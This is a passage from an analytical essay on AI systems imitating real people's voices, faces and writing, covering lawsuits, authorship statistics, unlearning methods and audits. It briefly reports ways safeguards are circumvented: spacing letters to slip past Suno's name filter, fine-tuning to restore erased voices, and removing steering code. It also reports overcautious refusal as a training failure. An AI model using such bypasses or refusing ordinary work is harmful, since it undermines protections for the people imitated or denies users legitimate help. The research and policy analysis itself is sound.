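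On 3 November, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers compared using an artist's name in a prompt to a producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", and argued that the First Amendment protects such shorthand, according to Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*. They also argued that Congress chose not to protect artistic style, so states can't protect it under another name. The Tokyo Ticker (2026), in *Your voice is not a genre*, reports that Suno also argued that the user, not Suno, writes the prompt, and that its training data has no field for artists' names.

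Suno's main factual claim is that its model never receives the artist's name. The company says its software replaces "Duran Duran", for example, with "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". If the model receives only those tags, the system has turned a request for a person into a request for a genre, and any closer resemblance is a coincidence.

The musicians reply that the filter often fails. Putting spaces between the letters of a name gets it past the filter, and Music Business Worldwide reports that the musicians point to tutorials in which Suno's paid affiliate marketers teach this. They also describe a case in which the filter caught the name of the salsa singer Héctor Lavoe, but Suno still produced a song with bright, slightly nasal vocals like his. This would count against Suno if listeners agreed about the resemblance, though many salsa singers have bright voices.

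The musicians make a weaker argument from the fact that Suno tells users when it replaces a name. They take this as proof that the system has identified exactly whom the user meant, but a simple lookup table could swap "Taylor Swift" for "Country Pop" even if the music model had learned nothing about her.

On 24 November the musicians amended their complaint to add sixteen plaintiffs, including The Chicks and the estates of Willie Colón and Sam Moore. The complaint now also covers Suno's v6 model, released in September, which the company says it built from scratch on licensed music. The musicians argue that a record label can license a recording but not the performer's identity. They say v6 still responds to names, and that it put Colón's name, with the accent, into the lyrics of a trombone salsa track.

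The next day, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of" the new filing, according to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026). The ruling is procedural. The motion challenged a complaint that the musicians had since replaced, and Suno can make its arguments again, The Tokyo Ticker explains. No court has yet decided whether typing a name into a music generator counts as description or as use of that person's identity. Suno will face related questions in California, where the owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights have filed separate suits that also allege misuse of voice, image and likeness, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.

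### Grammarly's unwitting reviewers

In the dispute over Grammarly, a writing assistant, the company supplied the names, whereas Suno's users supply them themselves. Schneider reports in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that for $12 a month, Grammarly's Expert Review feature gave users AI-generated comments under the names of Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson and dozens of working journalists, none of whom had agreed.

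One of those journalists, Julia Angwin, found out from a colleague's reporting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026). She sued Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026, and Grammarly disabled the feature the same day, after it had run for about seven months. ClaimDepot reports that Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, promised to redesign the feature and give experts more control over how they appear.

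Superhuman had defended the feature by saying that the experts' published works are publicly available and that it mentioned them for educational purposes, according to The Human2AI's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026). This is a poor defence of putting King's name on a new comment about a draft he has never seen, though it would be a good one for a program that quoted his published advice about adverbs and cited the source. Angwin's suit likewise objects to advice "that these experts did not give", as quoted in *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors*.

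Angwin also called the product an "imposter version" of her expertise, according to LegalReader. But the comments could cause the problem without sounding like her, so a program that compared their style with her articles might have missed it. A one-line rule against attributing new text to a real person without permission would have stopped the feature before launch.

In an essay quoted by FlowingData (2026), Angwin complains that the right of publicity covers only advertising in some states and only celebrities in others. She also finds the proposed federal reforms too narrow. The NO FAKES Act concerns replicas of a voice or an appearance, so it wouldn't cover a written comment. The EU's definition of a deepfake also excludes text.

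### Chatbots that speak as a real person

A chatbot that speaks as a real person makes claims about that person's life and opinions, which a pastiche needn't do. A pupil who interviews an AI Abraham Lincoln knows that Lincoln isn't answering, but may still believe an invented story about Lincoln's childhood. A living person can also lose a friend or a job because of an invented story.

A label at the top of the chat lets users know they are talking to a machine, but they still can't tell which of its statements the real person made. A screenshot of a single reply may also leave out the label. A service could reduce the risk by having the persona draw on documented statements and step out of character when it has to guess. It could also stop the persona from endorsing products or discussing the person's private life. An obvious parody, such as a prime minister announcing a plan to invade the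 moon, needs fewer of these precautions because people won't mistake it for real policy.

Personas of private people are harder to police, because the service has no information about them except what the user uploads. These personas can also be convincing, like the chatbot that imitated a researcher using ten years of private messages. The facts in those messages may have helped more than their style. If so, a filter that measured only style would miss much of what made the imitation convincing.

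### How authorship tests work

Authorship verification is a one-to-one check for text: a program compares two pieces of writing and estimates whether the same person wrote both. Traditional methods count very common words such as "but", "of" and "which", because writers use them on every subject and seldom think about them. One well-known measure, Burrows's Delta, averages the differences:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

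Here n is the number of words on the list, and zᵢ(A) is how many standard deviations text A's use of word i is above or below the average for a comparison group. A small Δ means the two texts depart from the average in similar ways.

Newer programs compute a style embedding with a network trained to tell authors apart. If every text by one author in the training data is about gardening, the network can learn to recognize that author by the subject instead of the style. Developers therefore try to train the network on pairs of texts by the same author on different subjects, and pairs by different authors on the same subject.

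Longer samples are more reliable because chance has less effect on how often a word appears. Suppose the columnist uses "but" 8 times per 1,000 words and a rival uses it 5 times. In an 800-word column, we would expect about 6 from her and 4 from the rival, and either count could easily be off by 2. Over twenty columns, we would expect 128 and 80, with a typical variation of around 10, so the difference is clear. Programs need less text because they combine hundreds of such clues, but a 60-word email will often contain no "but" at all.

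The choice of comparison authors also affects the answer. In 2013, the computer scientist Patrick Juola compared a crime novel by the unknown Robert Galbraith with books by J. K. Rowling and three other British novelists. Rowling was among the closest on every measure, and she soon admitted writing it. The comparison alone could show only that she was a better match than the other three. An error rate measured on novels with four candidate authors is therefore little help in predicting how the same program would do on emails with 10,000 candidates.

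These programs have a more basic limitation in detecting imitation, because they are built to determine who wrote a text. The columnist didn't write the chatbot's column, so a perfect verifier would always reject it as the columnist's work, however many readers it fooled. The verifier might do so by detecting a pattern in the model's writing that readers overlook. Improving the verifier could therefore make it worse at finding imitations. A service would have to test its program on deliberate imitations and on readers' judgments of them, as it would with voices.

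### A threshold taken from human writers

A similarity score for style means little until we know how alike people's work is when nobody is copying. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, make a version of this complaint about intellectual property cases, where analysts often compare works two at a time and have no way to tell whether a given distance is surprising. They propose comparing whole bodies of work, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form, it is

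(average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

Let A be the columnist's columns and B a chatbot's imitations. If the averages are 0.70 within A, 0.76 within B and 0.68 between them, the result is 0.10. To test whether 0.10 is more than chance, the program repeatedly shuffles all the texts into two random piles and recalculates the result. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a figure as large, the two bodies of work probably differ.

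Mukherjee and Chang often needed only 5 to 10 images or 7 to 20 texts per group. Five per group is close to the minimum for a strict test, because ten works can be split into two equal groups in only 126 ways, so the smallest possible probability is 1 in 126, or about 0.8%.

The method has limits as a check for impersonation. Mukherjee and Chang point out that a generator whose work is distinct overall may still copy occasionally, so they recommend a separate search for close matches. They also use embeddings that capture meaning, which helped the test distinguish patents in different technical fields. Applied to columns, such embeddings might separate those about rail strikes from those about tax rises but miss the writer's style, so a style embedding would be needed. Readers may also fail to notice a difference that the test can measure. In the art collection Mukherjee and Chang used, people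 could tell AI pictures from human ones only about 58% of the time, yet the test separated the two groups.

A service can still borrow the idea of a human baseline to judge single outputs. It could flag a text only if the text is closer to the protected writer's work than 99% of independent human work in the same style. Suppose the columnist has published 500 columns. The service collects one column each from 1,000 other satirists who weren't imitating her and records each column's highest similarity to any of her 500. If only ten score above 0.81, the threshold is 0.81.

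The baseline has to use the same search as the check. Suppose the service took the 99th percentile from single pairs of columns and then compared each new text with all 500. If the comparisons were independent, an innocent text would have a 1 − 0.99^500 chance, or over 99%, of matching at least one column.

This rule gives the model about as much freedom as human satirists have. It gives less protection to a writer whose style many others have absorbed, since many independent columns will be close to hers. That seems right, because by then her style has become a genre. But someone has to decide what counts as the same style. If the comparison group includes recipes and match reports, the threshold will be so low that ordinary satire triggers it, whereas if it contains only her admirers, hardly anything will. Statistics can't settle this choice, and Mukherjee and Chang leave the equivalent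 one to legal argument.

### Free styles and valuable names

Musicians also have strong reasons to want style left free for anyone to use. Isbell grew up near the studios of Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and the *Class Action Complaint* describes how the session players there mentored and shaped him. A rule that gave those players control over their sound could have kept him from drawing on it, just as it would keep Suno from doing so.

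The musicians answer that a teenager picks up a few influences over many years, whereas Suno trained on practically all the music on the internet and projects $1 billion in revenue by 2028. This is a serious complaint about training and competition from cheap songs. But it would be just as serious if users couldn't type a musician's name into a prompt, so it doesn't show that a style belongs to one person.

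Their argument about names is better. Suno could keep every style and stop responding to names, and the business it lost would show how much the names were worth. If customers left, the musicians would have a good claim to a share of the money. Suno's competitor Udio has announced a service that will credit and pay artists who opt in when users make songs with their voices. If customers hardly noticed, Suno would lose little by using a filter that also caught names with spaces in them.

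However, people also use names to describe sounds. Many can't describe a guitar tone except by naming someone who plays that way, and banning names would hurt them more than it would hurt a trained musician. Translating the name into a description and showing it to the user is a sensible compromise. Suno says it already does this, so much of the dispute is about whether the translation works.

### One column, three uses

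Suppose a user asks a chatbot for 700 words on a rail strike in the columnist's style and posts the result without a byline. The piece opens with a recipe and scores at most 0.78 for similarity to her work, below the 0.81 threshold, so the service allows it. Some readers will think of her, as they would with any pastiche. A score of 0.85 would justify checking for sentences copied from her columns, but still nobody would have claimed that she wrote the piece.

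Next the user puts her name at the top. The prose and the score haven't changed, but the column now misleads readers about who wrote it. A chatbot asked to add the byline should refuse unless she has agreed or the page makes the joke obvious. If the user adds the byline afterwards, the chatbot's maker won't know, and the site that publishes the column is responsible for taking it down.

Finally, the user asks for an email from her to her editor, saying that she has changed banks and giving an account number for this month's fee. At 60 words, with no recipe or sarcasm, it resembles her columns least, but it could do the most harm because the editor expects emails from her and pays her every month. The email contains almost no evidence for a style check, but the chatbot can detect a real person's name, a recipient who knows her and a request for money. Her assistant might need the same email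 for an honest reason. The chatbot could leave the name and account number blank, but a thief could easily fill them in, and the editor would be safer ringing her before he pays.

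## Training a model to make the judgement

In the columnist's email, the name, the recipient and the request for money are each harmless, and only the combination is suspicious. A threshold on one score can't capture that, so a developer might prefer to train the generator itself. Training can remove the model's ability to reproduce a person, or it can keep the ability and teach the model when to use it. Removing the ability is easier to specify, because the developer needs only a list of people and doesn't have to define what makes a copy wrong.

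### Making a speech model forget a voice

Deleting a person's recordings and retraining the model does little to stop it from copying their voice, because modern speech models can copy a voice that was not in their training data from a three-second sample. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained the speech model VoiceBox without the recordings of ten speakers. The average similarity between its copies and those speakers' samples fell only from 0.708 to 0.687.

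Their alternative, teacher-guided unlearning, changes how the model responds to an opted-out person's recording:

1. The developer makes two copies of the trained model. The "teacher" stays as it is, and the "student" will change.
2. The teacher receives a sentence without any voice sample. It reads the sentence in an arbitrary voice, which depends on the random noise it starts from.
3. The student receives the same sentence together with the opted-out person's recording. Training pushes its output towards the teacher's clip.
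4. The student also practises copying everyone else's recordings in the ordinary way, so that it keeps the skill.

The random voice matters because a user could undo a predictable disguise. If the student only raised the person's pitch, a user could lower it and recover the original voice. Training also requires a clip of another voice reading the same words with the same timing, which the teacher supplies because natural recordings like that don't exist.

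After this training, the program's similarity score for the ten opted-out speakers fell from 0.708 to 0.169. Recordings of two different people averaged 0.09 on the same scale, and a quarter of such pairs scored above 0.17, so the student's output resembled the speakers about as much as a stranger with a somewhat similar voice would. Listeners' average similarity rating also dropped, from 4.44 to 1.28 on a five-point scale. For other speakers, the program's score fell from 0.649 to 0.631, or 2.8% (the paper's conclusion gives 2.6%).

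Kim and colleagues also wanted to measure whether the replacement voices were random, and devised a score called spk-ZRF. For each test sentence, the student produces a clip from the opted-out person's recording, and the original model produces one from the text alone. A program converts each clip's embedding into a set of probabilities and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two sets, which is zero when they are identical. Over n sentences,

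spk-ZRF = 1 − (1/n) × Σ JSDᵢ

A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the student's voices are as random as the original model's. Training raised the score only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.871, and the untreated model already scores high. But a student that always answered in one average-sounding voice could also score well, because an average voice is fairly close to most others. Measuring how much the student's clips differ from each other would test randomness more directly.

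The method affected sound-alikes less than a similarity threshold would. For recordings of other people that scored above 0.40 for similarity to an opted-out speaker, the quality of the copy fell only slightly, from 0.637 to 0.622. This helps actors who sound like a star, but it might also let a forger submit an impressionist's recording in place of the star's.

### Steering the voice at run time

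TruS, a method that Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, built for a speech model called F5-TTS, needs no retraining. It works on activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers while it runs. The developer first averages the activations for 30 ordinary speakers to get a profile of a typical voice. When an opted-out person's recording arrives, the software subtracts this profile from the activations X that the recording produces. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction S that represents what sets this person apart. The software then reduces that part of the signal:

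new X = X − 1.2 × (X · S) × S

A factor of 1 would remove the component along S exactly, so 1.2 overshoots slightly. The software skips layers and steps where the person already resembles the typical voice.

| Method | Speech model | Opted-out speakers | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-guided unlearning | VoiceBox | In the training data | 0.708 | 0.169 |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | VoiceBox | Not in the training data | 0.678 | 0.186 |
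| Teacher-guided unlearning, repeated by Lee and colleagues | F5-TTS | In the training data | 0.657 | 0.510 |
| TruS | F5-TTS | In the training data | 0.657 | 0.477 |
| TruS | F5-TTS | Not in the training data | 0.668 | 0.488 |

The second row contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim that retraining methods can't handle people outside the training data. Their repeat of teacher-guided unlearning on F5-TTS is a more serious challenge to that method. It suppressed the opted-out voices much less and cut similarity for other speakers from 0.678 to 0.549. The method may suit VoiceBox better, or Lee's team, as rivals, may not have tuned it as well.

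TruS itself leaves a good deal of resemblance. Its score of 0.477 can't be compared with the 0.09 for strangers, because the VoiceBox scores come from a different comparison program. Without a listening test, it is hard to know whether a friend would still recognise the voice.

TruS has no effect on other speakers, because the software applies it only to people who have opted out. To recognize them, a service would have to store an embedding of each opted-out person and search the collection whenever a recording arrived, which would produce more false matches as the list grew. The published scores don't account for mistakes in this search.

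### Removing a named face

Image models usually connect a famous face with a name, so a developer can try to break the connection. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a separate network turns those numbers into a picture. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) retrain only the encoder. They write pairs of prompts, one with the celebrity and one without, and train a small network to tell the encoder's outputs for the two apart. They then adjust the encoder until the small network can no longer do so, while a penalty keeps the outputs for prompts without the celebrity close to their original values.

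After ten celebrities, including Angelina Jolie and Adam Driver, were removed from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a celebrity-recognition program identified them in fewer than 1% of the pictures requested under their names. Nearly all of the pictures still contained a face, which is worth checking because some rival methods scored well partly by drawing no face at all. The program also recognised 100 other celebrities less often, in 82.6% of their pictures, down from 89.8%. Removing only one person had almost no effect on how often it recognised the others.

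Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, explain why bystanders suffer. The numbers that represent Marilyn Monroe inside a model describe her in particular, but they also describe faces in general, and a crude edit removes both. Their method, CARE, calculates a narrower direction to remove:

d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

Here t represents the person to erase, the rows of B represent M other people or things to keep, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a setting. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks whatever the kept examples have in common, so the edit changes it little. The next table shows how much pictures of four other celebrities changed when various methods erased Monroe, measured by Fréchet inception distance, where 0 means no change.

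| Method | Bruce Lee | Melania Trump | Anne Hathaway | Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 76.2 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 73.1 |
| SPM | 32.7 | 25.3 | 22.9 | 19.3 |
| AdaVD | 7.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| CARE | 5.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

A large drift doesn't always destroy the likeness. A program that rates how well a picture fits a name rated the pictures of Bruce Lee as highly after MACE as before.

None of these four is a Monroe look-alike, and people who do resemble the erased person probably fare worse. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five erasure methods on objects, celebrities, styles and other content, and most did more damage to things that looked like the target than to random ones. Protecting look-alikes can weaken the erasure, however. CARE erased Bruce Lee less thoroughly when Upman and colleagues filled B with examples related to him.

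The developer must also decide whose face appears in place of the erased person's. *PIU* (2026) describes a method for a model that draws faces from embeddings, which reassigns the erased person to a close identity. Choosing a close identity can leave too much of the person's likeness in the output. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (2026) points out that an erased face may no longer match in a one-to-many search but still score above the threshold in a one-to-one check.

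### Teaching a model when to copy someone

Developers teach a model this judgement by giving it examples of requests and the right response to each. The training procedure proposed here combines methods that developers use for other kinds of refusal. The cited experiments test only parts of it, mostly on related problems.

It starts with pairs of requests that differ in a single fact:

| Fact that differs | First request | Second request | Proposed responses |
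|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | A bank advert in an actor's voice, under a licence the service has verified | The same advert without a licence | Comply; refuse |
| Label | A spoof interview with a minister, with a spoken notice at the start | The same interview without the notice | Comply; add the notice |
| Realism | A cartoon of a footballer being arrested | A picture of the arrest that looks like a photograph | Comply; offer the cartoon |
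| Claim of identity | A restaurant review in a critic's style | The same review under the critic's name | Comply; leave off the name |

Because the two requests in each pair are otherwise the same, the model can't get both answers right by reacting to a famous name or to the word "arrest". Some of the consent pairs should include a user who types "I have permission" without a verified licence, or the model will learn to accept that sentence as proof.

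Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, tested pairs of this kind for erasure. Their training matches a prompt such as "Henry Cavill waving" with the same scene without him, so that the model gives up the actor and keeps the wave. In one test they removed five kinds of object from an image model:

| Training prompts | Objects successfully removed | Other objects successfully kept |
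|---|---|---|
| The object's name alone | 89% | 47% |
| Varied scenes, without matching scenes to keep | 99% | 35% |
| Varied scenes in matched pairs | 95% | 73% |

Adding variety without pairs in effect made the model overcautious, and adding the pairs corrected most of that. With ten celebrities, the pairs reduced resemblance to the erased people for all five methods tested, but two of the methods produced worse likenesses of other people. The pairs train a model on what to leave out of a picture rather than when to refuse, so they support the recipe only by analogy.

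OpenAI came closer to training this judgement when it trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, because the model still had to name a speaker when what they said revealed who they were. After training, the model was better at refusing than at making these exceptions.

The middle responses in the table, adding a notice or offering a cartoon, are redirections. A reward that penalises both kinds of error can teach a model when to use them. Suppose the developer assigns these costs, which keep the earlier assumption that a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block:

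| Response | Cost if the request is harmless | Cost if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 90 |
| Redirect | 2 | 10 |
| Refuse | 10 | 0 |

If p is the probability of harm, the expected loss is 90p for complying, 2 + 8p for redirecting, and 10 − 10p for refusing. The model minimizes this loss by complying when p is below 2.4%, redirecting between 2.4% and 44%, and refusing above that. Without the option to redirect, it would refuse whenever p exceeded 10%. Redirection therefore spares many honest users a refusal, but it also gives some of them a cartoon when they would otherwise have got what they asked for.

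If the reward penalised only harmful answers, a model could earn a perfect score by refusing everything. Kim and colleagues' speech experiments had a similar failure. One method trained the model only on the opted-out speakers, pushing it away from its earlier output, and cut similarity for other speakers from 0.649 to 0.437. Another rewarded the model for differing from its earlier output on opted-out voices without specifying a new voice, and the model produced speech so garbled that a transcription program got 47% of the words wrong.

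Pairs can't cover every combination of facts, so training also uses written principles. One might read, "Do not present new words as a living person's real statement unless that person has agreed or the audience will see the joke." Human graders or a second model would score responses against it. A principle is easier to debate and revise than thousands of examples, but it doesn't settle the cases on which the four views disagree. For the hired actor who sounds like a star, the company has to decide whether the actor's consent or the audience's mistake matters more before anyone can mark the right answer. The model will then apply that decision to every such actor.

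### What training can't supply

Removal is an opt-out, so it protects only people who ask for it, and they must provide recordings. Kim and colleagues trained on roughly 15 minutes of speech per person, while TruS needs a single recording.

Removal also treats every use alike, so a satirist who asks for a prime minister's voice gets a random stranger's voice, just as a forger would. A model trained to make the judgement could in principle treat the two differently, but only based on what they type.

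Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. Kim and colleagues tried to restore the removed voices this way. With 15 minutes of speech per person, similarity rose to 0.735, higher than before the removal, although the model became much worse at copying anyone else. One minute per person wasn't enough. They argue that the attacker has really built a new, single-purpose voice copier, and could have done so with other software. This is a fair defence of the method, but it still leaves little protection for a politician with hundreds of hours of speeches online.

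Other methods are easier to reverse. Someone running TruS can delete the steering code. The face removal in *TEA* changes only the text encoder, so a user with a copy of the original encoder could presumably swap it back in. Further training can also weaken learned refusals.

Even an unmodified model may lack the information it needs. A chatbot that writes instructions for a separate speech generator may write "warm, low and slightly hoarse", but it doesn't receive the resulting audio, so it can't tell that the voice resembles a famous singer's. A model that produces audio directly has more information, but learning to speak doesn't necessarily teach it to compare speakers. GPT-4o still drifted into its users' voices after OpenAI had trained it to keep to a preset one.

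### Adding a separate checker

*Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) compares retraining the speech model StyleTTS2 with placing a filter in front of it. When the filter recognises a protected person's recording, it substitutes someone else's. The table gives the probability that a random copy of an allowed speaker is closer to its sample than a random copy of a protected speaker is to its own. At 0.5 the system treats the two groups alike, and at 1 it separates them completely.

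| Protected speakers | Best retrained model | Filter at its default threshold | Filter told the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.91 |

Retraining worked best when it protected only one person, though it made speech generated from that person's recordings harder to understand. With 100 people, most of the benefit was gone. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that the voices on a long list are close to one another, so training the model away from one protected speaker moves it towards another.

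The real filter failed completely because its threshold was far too loose, so it replaced allowed speakers' recordings about as often as protected ones. The last column shows what a filter could achieve if it never misidentified anyone, which no real program can do. A well-calibrated filter would perform between these two extremes, and for long lists it has much more room to improve than retraining has shown so far.

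A checker is also easier to maintain. Repeating teacher-guided unlearning took Lee and colleagues 430 hours on two graphics processors, whereas adding a person to a filter's list means computing one more embedding. A company can tighten a threshold in an afternoon or, as with AudioGuard, change a rule without retraining anything. A checker that examines the output instead of the upload can also catch a resemblance that the generator could not detect.

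The chatbot still needs trained judgement even with the checker, because the checker can't detect why the user wants the voice. The chatbot can use the conversation to set the starting probability of a match, and the checker can score the sound.

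## Auditing the judgement from outside

A company can quickly loosen its threshold for impersonation, and outsiders won't find out unless they test the service themselves. They need to measure how often it produces a real person's likeness, how often it refuses harmless requests, and whether either rate differs between groups of people. The same test should measure the first two, because a service could avoid producing likenesses by refusing everything.

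The likeness rate also depends on whether it is calculated per request or per picture produced. Suppose a service refuses 50 of 100 requests, and 10 of the 50 pictures it does produce show a real person. The rate is 10% of requests but 20% of pictures. Hoag and colleagues divided by requests in their Sony AI test, so a model with a strict filter could score well even if many of the pictures it did produce showed recognisable people.

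Differences between groups are harder to measure, because the measuring tool may work better on some groups than on others. In the Sony AI test, the fourteen models refused requests for better-known subjects only 1.2 times as often as requests for lesser-known ones, but produced likenesses of them 1.7 times as often. Hoag and colleagues warn that the second figure may be too high, since the program that looked for likenesses probably recognises famous subjects more easily.

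### What developers and outside testers have published

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't. OpenAI first tested GPT-Live with the outer filters off, before the model had any safety training, then twice more as the safeguards improved. This helps to separate the effects of training from those of the filters, though OpenAI gave no error rates for impersonation.

OpenAI did publish scores for some other risks, such as users' emotional reliance on the voice model. It built one of the tests from conversations that its older voice models had handled badly, so that test's scores don't estimate how often the new model fails in ordinary use.

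Outside testers can test the finished product but can't switch parts of it off. Sony AI, the Brennan Center and NewsGuard all tested image generators, but only Sony AI set out to measure likenesses. Its test did not cover uploaded photographs or voices.

### Finding out whom an image model knows

Outsiders can use the NAMESAKES method without the company's help. Alper and colleagues compared a model's pictures of 1,269 public figures with its pictures of invented people with similar names. They took the real names from Wikipedia, using page views to cover every level of fame, and replaced the parts of each with similarly spelled names that began with the same letters.

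ArcFace turned the faces into embeddings, and the first measure was how widely the four pictures for each name were spread:

δ = (1/4) × Σ |eᵢ − ē|²

Here eᵢ is the embedding of one picture and ē is the average of the four. Because each embedding has length 1, the formula simplifies to ¾ × (1 − c), where c is the average cosine between two of the pictures. Four identical faces give 0, and a low value suggests that the model has learned a particular face for the name. Altered names averaged 0.58 on SDXL-Base, an open image model, so their pictures had an average cosine of only about 0.23.

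Some models draw much the same face for every name they haven't learned, so the images for each of those names also form a tight cluster. Alper and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the similarity between a name's average face and the nearest average face for any other name. A face that appears under many names is probably not a likeness of any of the people named.

The evaluation metric was AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random real name above a random altered one. Guessing would give 0.5.

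| Model | All names | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

The method did worse on less famous people, and for the least famous tenth its AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. These lower figures don't necessarily show a flaw in the method, because the models may never have learned those people's faces.

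The method can't establish much about private people. Everyone in the collection has a Wikipedia article, and a test of names doesn't involve uploaded photographs, which are the main risk to private people.

All four models were open, so the researchers could run them themselves. If a commercial service refuses a name, an auditor has no faces to compare and can't tell whether the model could have drawn the person. If the service quietly replaces a politician's name with "a politician in a dark suit", the pictures will vary and the model will appear unable to draw the politician. Unlearning could cause the opposite mistake. If a developer has made the model draw one fixed substitute whenever a user names a certain actor, the four pictures will match each other without showing the actor.

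Alper and colleagues advise against using the method as a final verdict on a single name. They also checked the underlying ArcFace face comparison against people's judgements, using 100 celebrities and nine raters for each. The correlation was 0.74 for White celebrities, 0.44 for Black celebrities and 0.36 for Asian celebrities, and it was lower for women than for men. These figures are imprecise because the 100 celebrities were split into groups. But an audit that relied on ArcFace alone could report that a model treats two groups differently when the difference came from ArcFace.

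### Automatic judges of pictures and voices

An audit of thousands of outputs usually needs a program to look for likenesses. To choose theirs, Hoag and colleagues tested fourteen vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 14,809 images of celebrities, characters and logos. The best, a version of Qwen3-VL, was right 67.7% of the time and had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 71.3%. Answering "no" for every picture would have been right 54% of the time.

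These totals imply that the detector found about 86% of the likenesses but correctly cleared only about 52% of the other pictures. The second figure may understate its accuracy, because the human labels recorded whether a picture showed one intended subject, while the detector checked for any recognisable celebrity, character or logo. If a search for Batman returned a picture of Superman, a correct "yes" would apparently have counted as an error.

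A judge can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) includes well-known pictures in which a synthetic face replaces the public figure's, to test whether models identify the person from the face or from memory of the original picture. Auditors could similarly include some pictures with the right costume and setting but the wrong face.

*SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether audio models detect a change of speaker. Each model received five turns by one speaker from a dialogue and a separate sample of that speaker's voice. Each of the 606 dialogues came in three versions: unaltered, with one turn converted to a voice of the other gender, and with one turn converted to a similar voice.

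The best of twelve models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 64.7% on a measure where always answering "same speaker" would score 50%. The best embedding-based method scored 64.9%. Gemini detected 72% of the gender changes but only 39% of the changes to a similar voice, and it reported a change in 26% of the dialogues that had none. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Adding the other speakers' words as text made most of the models worse at detecting changes. GPT-4o's audio model detected 33% of the gender changes without the text and 6% with it, presumably because a conversation that made sense as text seemed consistent. An auditor should therefore hide the transcript and the original request from a program meant to judge the sound.

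It is also better to ask which of several recordings, including some of strangers, an output most resembles than to ask for a plain yes or no. Gemini chose the closest of three voices correctly 81.5% of the time, and some embedding methods did so 99% of the time.

Tang and Groh (2026) give further evidence in *VIPBench* that accuracy at verifying speakers doesn't guarantee agreement with listeners. They collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 people on whether two clips had the same speaker. The program that best predicted the listeners' answers had an error rate of 12% at verifying speakers, while several of the programs it beat had rates below 2%. It agreed with the majority on 79% of pairs, compared with 73% for the average listener. It could therefore replace one listener, but it explained only 61% of the non-chance variation in the answers.

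### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An auditor who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct the overall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that medical researchers have long used for imperfect tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the judge clears. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 flags 30% of a service's pictures. The true rate is then 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 pictures, about 143 show a real person. The judge flags 129 of those and 171 of the other 857.

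The auditor has to estimate both error rates from pictures that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. With 1,000 test pictures and 100 labelled pictures of each kind, the 14% has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points either way. Most of that comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Labelling 180 pictures without a likeness and 20 with one would take the same work and cut the margin to about 9 points.

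The correction fails when the labelled pictures differ too much from the ones in the audit. Sony AI's detector flagged about 8% of the results for described celebrities. With a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.52, the formula gives a true rate of about −105%. If the detector had been wrong about 48% of harmless pictures, it would have flagged far more than 8%, so its specificity in the main test must have been much higher. Without human labels for those pictures, nobody can calculate the corrected rate.

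*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines another risk, which arises when an auditor compares two services. Suppose generator A makes photorealistic pictures and generator B makes paintings. The judge detects 90% of the likenesses of real people in A's pictures but only 50% in B's, and it clears 90% of the pictures without such a likeness from both. If 20% of A's pictures and 30% of B's show real people, the judge flags 26% of A's and 22% of B's. An auditor who uses A's error rates to correct both figures will report 20% for A and 15% for B, which ranks them in the wrong order.

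Fiedler found a reversal of this kind when comparing two language models on exam questions. Sony AI's labelled synthetic pictures all came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so they would be a poor basis for correcting the other thirteen models' results. Each service needs its own labelled sample, at least until the auditor has shown that the judge's error rates are similar across services.

### What a clean result proves

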